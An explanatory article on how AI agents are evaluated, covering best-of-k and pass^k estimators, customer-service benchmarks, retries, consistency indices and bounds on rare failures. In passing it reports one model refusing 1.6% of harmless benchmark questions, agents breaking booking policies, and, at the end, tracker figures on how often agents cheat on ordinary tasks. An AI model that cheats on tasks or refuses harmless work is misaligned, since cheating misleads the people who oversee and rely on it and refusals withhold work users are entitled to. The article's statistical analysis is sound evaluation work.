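The unbiased best-of-k estimate gives the highest of m scores a weight of k/m. There were 71 human attempts, or about ten per task, so the top attempt on a task has a weight of about 40% in a best-of-four estimate. Google DeepMind estimated the best of sixteen from 24 runs, only one and a half separate sets of sixteen, which would give the top run a weight of two thirds.

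In an extreme case, 23 runs score 0.5 and one scores 2.0. The mean is 0.56, and the unbiased estimate of the best of sixteen is 1.5. Without the lucky run, that estimate would be 0.5. One success in 24 is consistent with a true chance of scoring 2.0 anywhere from about 0.1% to 21% (the exact 95% interval), and over that range the expected best of sixteen ranges from about 0.53 to 1.97. So these 24 runs give a good estimate of the typical run but very little information about what an agent would achieve with a 32-hour budget.

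The company's intervals may not reflect this uncertainty. The company repeatedly drew sixteen runs from the 24, recorded the highest score each time, and took the interval from the percentiles of those scores. If it drew with replacement, as is usual for a bootstrap, the 95% interval for a task runs from the fifth-highest score to the highest. The interval cannot extend above the best observed run, even though a new set of sixteen might well contain a better one. It also measures how much the result of a single 32-hour budget varies, not the error in the estimated average result.

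### RE-Bench since 2024

Agents have improved a great deal on these tasks. Google DeepMind gives an average score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it tested in a mode called Deep Think. The newer model therefore beat the reference solutions on average. The scale compares the model with those solutions and not with the human experts' 71 attempts, so a score of 1.27 does not necessarily mean that it beat the experts by 27%.

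A very different statistic appears on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page. It takes runs that METR published for its work on time horizons, marks each as a success or failure, and gives the share of successes:

| Model | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
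| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro therefore has an average above the reference solution by one method and fails about two thirds of its runs by the other. These results are compatible because an agent with a 35% chance of success on each attempt at a task would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 99.9% of the time. The two results also differ in scaffold, tasks and scoring.

The 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench has little room left to separate the strongest models, and newer models are now available. The large gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from early 2026, is harder to interpret because, with only seven tasks, a difference in how the agents were set up could affect a large part of the score.

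Google DeepMind's publications use different statistics for different purposes. The Gemini 3.1 Pro summary gives a single-attempt score of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench average appears in the section on severe risks, where the company assesses whether a model is close to automating the work of its AI researchers. Using the best of many attempts makes sense there, because an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should give the agent every reasonable chance to show it. Both Gemini models stayed below the company's alert threshold, which must be above 1.27 if it has not changed.

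However, a comparison between models requires the same number of attempts for each. In the cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge at least once 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, but part of that increase may be due to a difference in the number of attempts. On a newer set of 13 more realistic challenges, Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish. This result is more reassuring if the model had many attempts than if it had few.

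More recent publications also use other evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists MLE-Bench, another benchmark of machine-learning engineering, among its general tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a "holistic" assessment of the risks from automated AI research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the research process, but finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A high best-of-sixteen score on self-contained tasks is compatible with that finding, because much of research has no scoring program that could pick the best of sixteen attempts.

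## Success on every attempt: customer-service and business agents

An airline needs an agent that changes a customer's flight correctly every time, because it can't let the agent make sixteen attempts and keep the best one. To measure this reliability, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k trials at a task succeed.

### Simulated customers

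τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records in the company's database. It also gets a written policy to follow. The customer model has private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and also wants to know both amounts.

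The instructions and the policy together allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any required information, such as the two amounts. An agent can still pass this check after breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

Every trial uses the same database and instructions, but the customer model words its messages differently each time. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, which means much of the variation came from the customer. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models they tested in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of trials on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

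### Estimating pass^k

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its trials are independent, all k trials succeed with probability pᵏ. With c successes in m trials, Yao and colleagues estimate this by

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only successes. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the matching estimate of pass@k. With eight successes in ten trials and k = 8, there are 45 possible sets of eight, and only one of them has no failures. The estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%.

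*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing information-retrieval agents, uses this example and concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of a good experience. But ten trials at one task can't support such a precise conclusion. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 16.8% of the time. In ten trials, it would produce these estimates:

| Successes in ten trials | How often this happens | Estimate of pass^8 |
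|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

These estimates average 16.8%, as they should, but most of them are far from that figure. The estimator becomes useful when an evaluator averages its estimates over many tasks.

The shortcut (c/m)ᵏ gives 16.8% for eight successes in ten, which happens to be the true value here, but it averages 28.7% over many sets of ten trials. Because pᵏ rises increasingly steeply as p grows, a lucky set of trials raises the estimate by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The shortcut therefore overestimates pass^k on average, while the equivalent shortcut for pass@k underestimates it.

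Both formulas assume that no trial affects another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires earlier trials to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the agent cancels an order in the first trial, the evaluator has to restore the order before the second.

### Why pass@1 does not determine pass^k

Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

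For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when the agent has the same chance on every task, and it rises as the tasks become more unequal. With k = 2 the relation is exact:

pass^2 = p̄² + V

where p̄ is the average success probability and V is its variance between tasks. Raising pass@1 to the power k leaves out the contribution of unequal tasks, so it gives too low a value. For GPT-4o on the shop tasks, 0.612⁸ is 2.0%, less than a tenth of the measured pass^8.

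The 2.0% is the chance that GPT-4o would correctly serve eight customers in a row if each had a different, randomly chosen request. Pass^8 is instead the chance that it would do so if all eight had the same randomly chosen request, so the "eight users in a row" in *AgentWorld* would all have to want the same thing.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that any hidden condition shared by the trials raises the chance that all of them succeed and lowers the chance that at least one does. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the servers are quiet and 50% when they are busy, and each is equally common. Eight trials run at independent random times all succeed 5.8% of the time (0.7⁸), but eight trials run in one sitting, under the same server conditions, all succeed 21.7% of the time. An evaluator who runs every trial on one afternoon may therefore overestimate how reliable the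 agent will be over a month.

### Five hundred business tasks, twenty times each

Microsoft's Thinkingbox-Bench applies pass^k to a wider range of office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The companies are fictional, but the researchers based the tasks on confidential support cases. A trial passes only if the final database matches the reference, with no missing or extra changes. Only 30 tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message, so on the other 477, an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes.

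The researchers tested 18 models, with 20 trials per task and a fresh copy of the database each time. That is 10,140 trials per model. The table shows the seven models with the highest pass@1:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
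| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are tied on pass@1, since the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either score (1.9 and 1.6 points). But Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 trials, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4. It also failed 106 tasks in all 20, so it had the same result every time on 347 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4.

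The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues use the shortcut (c/m)ᵏ. They explain that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes between models on difficult tasks. When k equals the number of trials, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed every time. A task passed in 19 of 20 trials adds nothing to that estimate, but counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, under the shortcut. Grok-4.3 therefore has a published pass^20 of 0.72% even though it didn't pass any task all 20 times.

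Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it passed on every attempt. This figure probably comes from the strict count, because Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 tasks and a single task with 19 successes would have raised the shortcut's value to 47.6%. On the strict count for both models, Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 22 points, not 17. A smaller k, such as 5, would have avoided most of the problem, because the unbiased estimate is then above zero for any task with at least five successes.

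On this evidence, a company would get about the same number of failures from either agent. Opus 5's failures would be more concentrated in certain kinds of request. It passed 81% of trials on retail tasks but only 50% on hotel bookings, so the company could send some kinds of request to staff and leave the rest to the agent. GPT-5.4 failed at least once on most of the tasks it could solve, which makes its failures harder to plan for. Its higher pass@20 indicates that it would be the better choice if the company could detect every failure and safely try again.

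The company would need more than 20 trials of a particular kind of request before leaving it to the agent. An agent with a true success rate of 86% passes 20 trials in a row about 5% of the time, so a perfect record on one task doesn't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven.

### Four versions of an easy question

Rerunning an identical task doesn't show whether an agent would cope with a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) extends pass^k to groups of related questions. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, tests single answers and not agents. It has 136 families of four prompts, most of them about images. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the front of a picture. The other prompts in a family change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill.

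Each model answers every prompt six times. Family pass^4 is the estimated probability that four answers to each of the four prompts are all correct, which takes 16 successes:

family pass^4 = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of correct answers to prompt j, and Π means that the four fractions are multiplied together. If a model gets all six answers right on three prompts and five out of six on the fourth, it is right 96% of the time. Its family pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

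| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^4 (one prompt) | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five models have a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, most of the drop comes from varying the prompt rather than repeating it. Its pass^4 is 93.8%, well above the 83.5% (0.956⁴) expected if repeated attempts at a prompt were independent, so it mostly gets a given prompt either right every time or wrong every time. Its family pass^4 is 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% (0.938⁴) expected if failures on different prompts in a family were independent, so a small change to a question makes it almost a new test.

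Family pass^4 reflects consistent failure as well as inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 (at least one success in the 16 answers) and family pass^4 the "Family Reliability Gap". A model that always fails one prompt and always solves the other three gets 100% on family pass@4 and 0% on family pass^4, even though its results on each prompt never vary. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

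The researchers selected questions in a way that lowers the scores relative to ordinary easy ones, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often these models are reliable on everyday questions. They kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models did. They later removed one variant from each family, usually the easiest one for the models.

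Kelly and colleagues reply that 16 of the 18 evaluated models came out after they collected the data. Those models' failures therefore did not affect which prompts entered the collection, but the evaluated models' answers did influence the later quality checks and the choice of which variant to remove. Newer models may also share weaknesses with older ones, and selecting questions that some model gets wrong still produces an unusual set.

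The human comparison is also limited. Four people tried each initial prompt without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three succeeded. On the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the pass@1 of the best models. They did not answer four versions of each question four times, so there is no human figure for family pass^4.

### Errors that are not the agent's

Pass^k is very sensitive to occasional errors in the test. If a grader wrongly fails a random 1% of trials, a perfect agent's pass@1 falls to 99%, but its pass^20 falls to 0.99²⁰, about 82%.

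Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed call to the model, as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from 15 of their models, 63 (0.7%) ended this way. If such errors were equally likely in every trial, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^20 of 87%. Counting them as failures may be right from the point of view of a customer, who gets no help either way, but the score then depends on the reliability of the service as well as the agent.

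The customer model can also cause failures. Li and colleagues used two language models to check its statements for claims unsupported by its instructions or the conversation. In 1,000 conversations with each agent, these checkers flagged about 53 statements to GPT-5.4 and 9 to Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of the flags across all agents. If false information from the customer spoiled a random 2.5% of GPT-5.4's trials, the agent would fail at least once on about 40% of the tasks it would otherwise pass every time. The simulated customer may therefore account for part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5. The actual effect is probably smaller, because many unsupported statements do no harm and some tasks are likely to produce more of them than others. GPT-5.4 may also have asked more questions that the customer had no information to answer.

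A wrong reference answer, by contrast, fails a correct agent every time, so it lowers pass@1 and pass^k equally. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader requires $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that repairing invalid tasks substantially raised strong models' scores. It also found a flaw in the original scoring that had inflated some models' scores. In the original τ-bench study, Yao and colleagues traced 4 of 40 failures to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they corrected.

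A genuine but rare behaviour can have a large effect on pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its responses on Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless.

### Choosing k

Pass^k can never rise as k grows, and it falls for any agent with mixed results on at least one task, so Opus 5's decline from 66.5% to 47.5% is unsurprising by itself. It is more useful to compare agents at the same k, but their order can depend on which k the evaluator picks. GPT-5.4 is 7 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at k = 1 and far behind it at k = 20.

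Requiring every trial to succeed can also be stricter than necessary. A company with 1,000 similar requests a day and a 99% success rate should expect about ten failures a day, and can hire staff to deal with them. Its chance of a day with no failures is 0.004%, but that figure doesn't help it plan. Pass^k is more useful when one failure spoils the whole result. For example, if an agent has to prepare a monthly payroll correctly for a year, k is 12 because all twelve payrolls must be correct.

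*Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a more flexible measure, G-Pass@k, which is the probability that at least a chosen share of k trials succeed. For example, an evaluator could measure how often at least 18 of 20 trials succeed. This avoids treating 19 successes the same as none, but the evaluator has to justify the chosen share as well as k.

### When the agent can try again

Pass^k treats a failed trial as final, although many systems can retry. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, notices every failure, and gets one more independent attempt. Its success rate rises to 96%, and its pass^8 rises from 17% to 72%. For such a system, each trial should include the retry, so that pass^k measures the reliability of the whole process.

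The benefit of a retry depends on the agent detecting its failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed the database, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from its last tool call. If the agent in the example detected only the remaining third of its failures, one retry would raise its pass^8 to just 28%.

In 43% of the failed trials, the database also contained a change that the task didn't call for, such as a duplicate record or an update to the wrong customer, and a retry might not undo it. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, uses pass^k because repeated attempts are impractical in that setting. Even where retries are possible, they cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends including failed attempts, recovery work and the time people spend on review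 in the cost per success.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested retries on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Letting an agent based on GPT-5 retry up to five times after a failure raised its pass^3 from 45.4% to 55.7%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, pass^3 rose to 63.2%. The feedback drew on the benchmark's own evaluation, so these gains show what retries can do with dependable feedback, which an ordinary user may not provide.

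### Testing whether reliability has changed

Two agents can have the same pass^k but succeed consistently on different tasks, and a change to an agent can make it reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore use tests that compare results on the same tasks before and after a change, with three trials per task in each condition.

The first is McNemar's test, which Liu and colleagues used on leaderboard entries. Here it counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three trials. Let b be the number of tasks that become reliable by this standard and c the number that stop being reliable. The test statistic is

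χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and the change is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

The second, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, uses the change in the number of successes on each task. It leaves out tasks with no change, ranks the others by the size of the change regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. Suppose five tasks change by +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3. The three smallest changes share the average rank of 2, and +2 and +3 rank 4 and 5. The ranks of the improvements add up to 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 13 out of a possible 15. The expected total would be 7.5 if gains and losses were equally likely.

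In one experiment, the researchers rewrote ambiguous instructions to state more clearly what the task required. An asterisk marks a significant result:

| Model | Pass^3 before | Pass^3 after | Net gain in reliable tasks (McNemar) | Average gain in successes per task (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 48* | 0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 22* | 0.089 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 9 | 0.141* |

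The two tests give different results for two of the three models. Kimi succeeded more often, but many of its gains were on tasks that it still did not solve every time. A rise from zero to two successes out of three counts in the Wilcoxon test but not in McNemar's. A larger share of Claude's improvement came from tasks that reached three successes out of three. McNemar's test suits an evaluator who wants to know which tasks are safe to delegate, while the Wilcoxon test is better for detecting gradual progress.

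The same net change in reliable tasks is weaker evidence when it is the difference between larger numbers of gains and losses. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents plans based on their earlier attempts. GPT-5 had a net gain of 15 reliable tasks and Claude had a net loss of 15, but only Claude's change was significant. The formula implies that fewer than 59 of Claude's tasks became reliable or stopped being reliable, compared with at least 59 of GPT-5's.

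The gains from clearer instructions suggest that some apparent unreliability comes from the tasks. If an instruction has two reasonable meanings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that varies its interpretation will pass some attempts and fail others, even if it carries out each interpretation perfectly. However, the researchers used the grading program to write the clearer instructions, so the agents also received hints about what the grader would check.

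Removing randomness from the model was a less dependable way to improve results. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used software that prevents other users' requests from affecting the calculation. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the OpenCUA agent but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for one based on a small Qwen model. Even with these settings, both agents solved some tasks in one trial and failed them in another.

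## Whether reliability is improving: the Princeton study of fifteen models

Accuracy on agent benchmarks has climbed steadily, but reliability may not have improved at the same rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over 24 months of releases, the study's combined reliability score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on general-assistant tasks.

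The Princeton researchers used GAIA's validation questions and the airline tasks of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers kept only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They then tested the agents with paraphrased instructions, with tool faults and with changed data formats.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

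Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar repeated trials are. Its four metrics compare the outcomes, the mix of actions, the order of the actions and the resources used.
- Robustness is how much accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. Its three metrics cover tool faults, changed formats and paraphrased instructions. Each is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
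- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration is high if, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. Discrimination is how often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure. The Brier score, based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a booking, and how serious the violations are. A language model judges both.

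Progress was uneven. Calibration improved noticeably and rule violations became less common. Most models already coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. *Key Findings*, on the project's Holistic Agent Leaderboard website, gives the same overall picture and describes a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

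### The outcome-consistency index

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The outcome-consistency index is the average of this value over all tasks. If two trials of a task have the same outcome with probability A, the value for that task is 2A − 1.

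| True success rate | Chance that two trials agree | Index | Average estimate from five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, as does one that always succeeds. The score is designed this way because a company can plan around an agent that fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task gets only 0.64, so many users may consider an agent dependable even if its score looks mediocre.

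### Consistency still depends on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". For outcome consistency, this is not true in general. Consider three invented versions of an agent on 100 tasks:

| Version | Accuracy | Index | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30 tasks and never the other 70 | 30% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Also solves 40 of those 70 half of the time | 50% | 0.60 | 31% |
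| Solves the same 40 tasks 90% of the time | 66% | 0.86 | 54% |

The second version is at least as good as the first on every task and better on 40 of them, but its consistency index is much lower. The third version is more than twice as accurate as the first but also has a lower index than it. On any one task, the index falls as the success rate rises from zero to 50%, then rises as the success rate increases further. Agents that are starting to solve harder tasks will therefore tend to become less consistent.

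The same thing happened with real agents. The within-task variances that Mustahsan and colleagues found on the hardest GAIA questions imply an index of 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the newer GPT-5 was less reliable than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o nearly always failed those questions.

An agent with high accuracy must also have a high index. If its average success rate is a, its index can't be below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy but 0.64 at 90%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is trivially consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Their reply is fair for the top of the accuracy range, but it doesn't address the loss of consistency at lower accuracy, where agents begin to solve new tasks.

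Their appendix describes the index as normalised by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level". The published formula instead divides by 0.25, the largest variance at any accuracy. At accuracy a, the largest possible variance within tasks is a(1 − a), and using that value would turn the index into the intraclass correlation. On the hardest GAIA questions, this would put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4o. Neither version removes the influence of accuracy. (The paper's acknowledgements mention that readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so the appendix wording may be a remnant of that version.)

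This dependence on accuracy may explain some of the study's more surprising results. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler possibility is that small models have more tasks that they fail on every trial, and each of those tasks counts as perfectly consistent.

Consistency on GAIA usually rose or fell steadily with question difficulty, depending on the model, though the researchers had also expected it to be lowest on medium-difficulty questions. This could happen if weak models sometimes solve the easy questions and never solve the hard ones, while strong models always solve the easy questions and sometimes solve the hard ones.

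Faulty tasks can raise the index too, because an agent that fails every time because the answer key is wrong gets a 1 for that task. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy and predictability improved for most agents, but consistency did not reliably improve.

### The bias from using five trials

With K trials, an evaluator has only the observed success rate to put into the formula. On average, the result is

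(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For a task that an agent passes half the time, with five trials, this is 0 + 1/5, or 0.2. Five trials can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score is 0.04. One time in sixteen, all five trials have the same outcome and the score is 1.

Rabanser and colleagues state that their formula uses the "biased sample variance", so it does not correct for this. The correction is easy because the bias has the same form for every agent. If C is the index calculated from K trials, the unbiased estimate is

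(K × C − 1) / (K − 1)

With five trials, the correction lowers an index of 0.60 to 0.50. The corrected value for a single task can be negative, but the average over many tasks is unbiased.

The bias can't explain the lack of progress. Every model had five trials per task, so the bias shrinks all expected differences by one fifth and leaves their order unchanged. A true gain of 0.10 would appear as 0.08. The index therefore overstates the agents' consistency and slightly understates any improvement. The bias is a bigger problem when comparing studies that ran different numbers of trials. An agent with a true index of 0.50 would get 0.75 on average with two trials per task, 0.60 with five and 0.525 with twenty.

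Chance error is a bigger concern on τ-bench, which has only 26 tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each task five times. All five outcomes match on 60% of tasks, one differs from the other four on 20%, and two differ from the other three on the remaining 20%. The agent's index is 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.08 when used as an estimate for the wider population of such tasks. A difference of 0.1 between two models would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise. A trend across 15 models is stronger evidence than one comparison, although all of them attempted the same 26 tasks.

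Temperature settings may also have affected the trend. The researchers used temperature 0 except for reasoning models, which don't let users set the temperature and so ran at their defaults. If reasoning models are more common among the newer releases, and default settings make outcomes more variable, the study understates how much reliability has improved. The effect is probably small, because temperature 0 did not make scores steadier in the KTH experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

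### What the combined score contains

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Each of those has its own components, which gives these weights:

| Component | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | 1/9 |
| Consistency of actions (mix and order, equally) | 1/9 |
| Consistency of resource use | 1/9 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1/9 |
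| Robustness to changed formats | 1/9 |
| Robustness to paraphrased instructions | 1/9 |
| Brier score | 1/3 |

The Brier score has three times the weight of outcome consistency, and it also depends on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average squared error from 1, so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate gets 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%. Some of the small rise in the overall score may therefore come from higher accuracy.

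Robustness to tool faults and robustness to changed formats together make up two ninths of the overall score, and most models are already near the maximum on both. This limits how fast the overall score can rise. If every other component improved by 0.10, the overall score would rise by less than 0.08.

Consistent actions are not always desirable either. An agent that fixes a bug in a different way each time loses points even if every fix works. Rabanser and colleagues consider measuring this consistency useful for audits but suggest leaving it out when evaluating open-ended creative work.

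They exclude safety from the total because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would lose almost nothing. They therefore report safety separately and treat any decline as a reason for concern by itself. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

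with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. This score has the weakness that led them to exclude it from the total. An agent with serious violations on 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does an agent with minor violations on 4%. A company would need the number of serious violations as well as the score.

### Other weightings and pass^k

The equal weights are a default, and Rabanser and colleagues encourage users to choose their own. A company that uses an agent's stated confidence to decide which cases to check would give more weight to calibration and find clearer progress. A user who cares mostly about getting the same outcome on every run would find less progress. The conclusion that overall reliability rose slowly therefore depends on the weights, but the finding that individual models have low outcome consistency doesn't.

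Pass^k would probably show more improvement. It can't fall when an agent's success rates rise or stay the same on every task, as the invented example shows. A large enough gain in accuracy also guarantees a higher pass^k. Pass^5 always lies between a⁵ and a, where a is the average success rate, so if an agent's accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its pass^5 must rise from at most 30% to at least 33%. The drawback is that pass^k combines ability with steadiness, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate.

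One alternative is to take the tasks an agent solves at least once and calculate the share it solves every time. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on Thinkingbox-Bench, and this share was 28% for GPT-5.4, 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. This is only one benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks at least once than the other two, but the results suggest that consistency can improve a great deal from one model to the next. The newest OpenAI model in the Princeton study is GPT-5.5, so the slow progress up to mid-2026 may not have continued.

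The study is good evidence that agents up to mid-2026 often failed at tasks they were able to solve. It is weaker evidence that their reliability hardly improved, because an agent's score on the main consistency metric can fall when the agent gets better at hard tasks.

### Rare failures

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend that benchmarks report rare outcomes and their severity as well as means. Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many trials, and a perfect record may be weak evidence about that rate.

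If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value for which this chance is 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is approximately

3/n

Suppose an agent broke no rules in five trials at each of the 26 airline tasks. If the 130 trials were independent, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%. They may not be independent, because some requests may lead an agent to break a rule every time while others never do. In that case, the number of tasks matters more than the number of trials, and up to 11% of similar airline requests might lead to violations.

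Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which by the same rule would require three billion hours without one. Nobody can establish rates this low by ordinary repeated testing. Pan and colleagues recommend combining several methods, including accelerated tests, which put a system under unusual stress to provoke rare failures sooner, and analysis of how each component might fail.

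### Cheating in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Recent figures on cheating by agents show how much the number of runs matters. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

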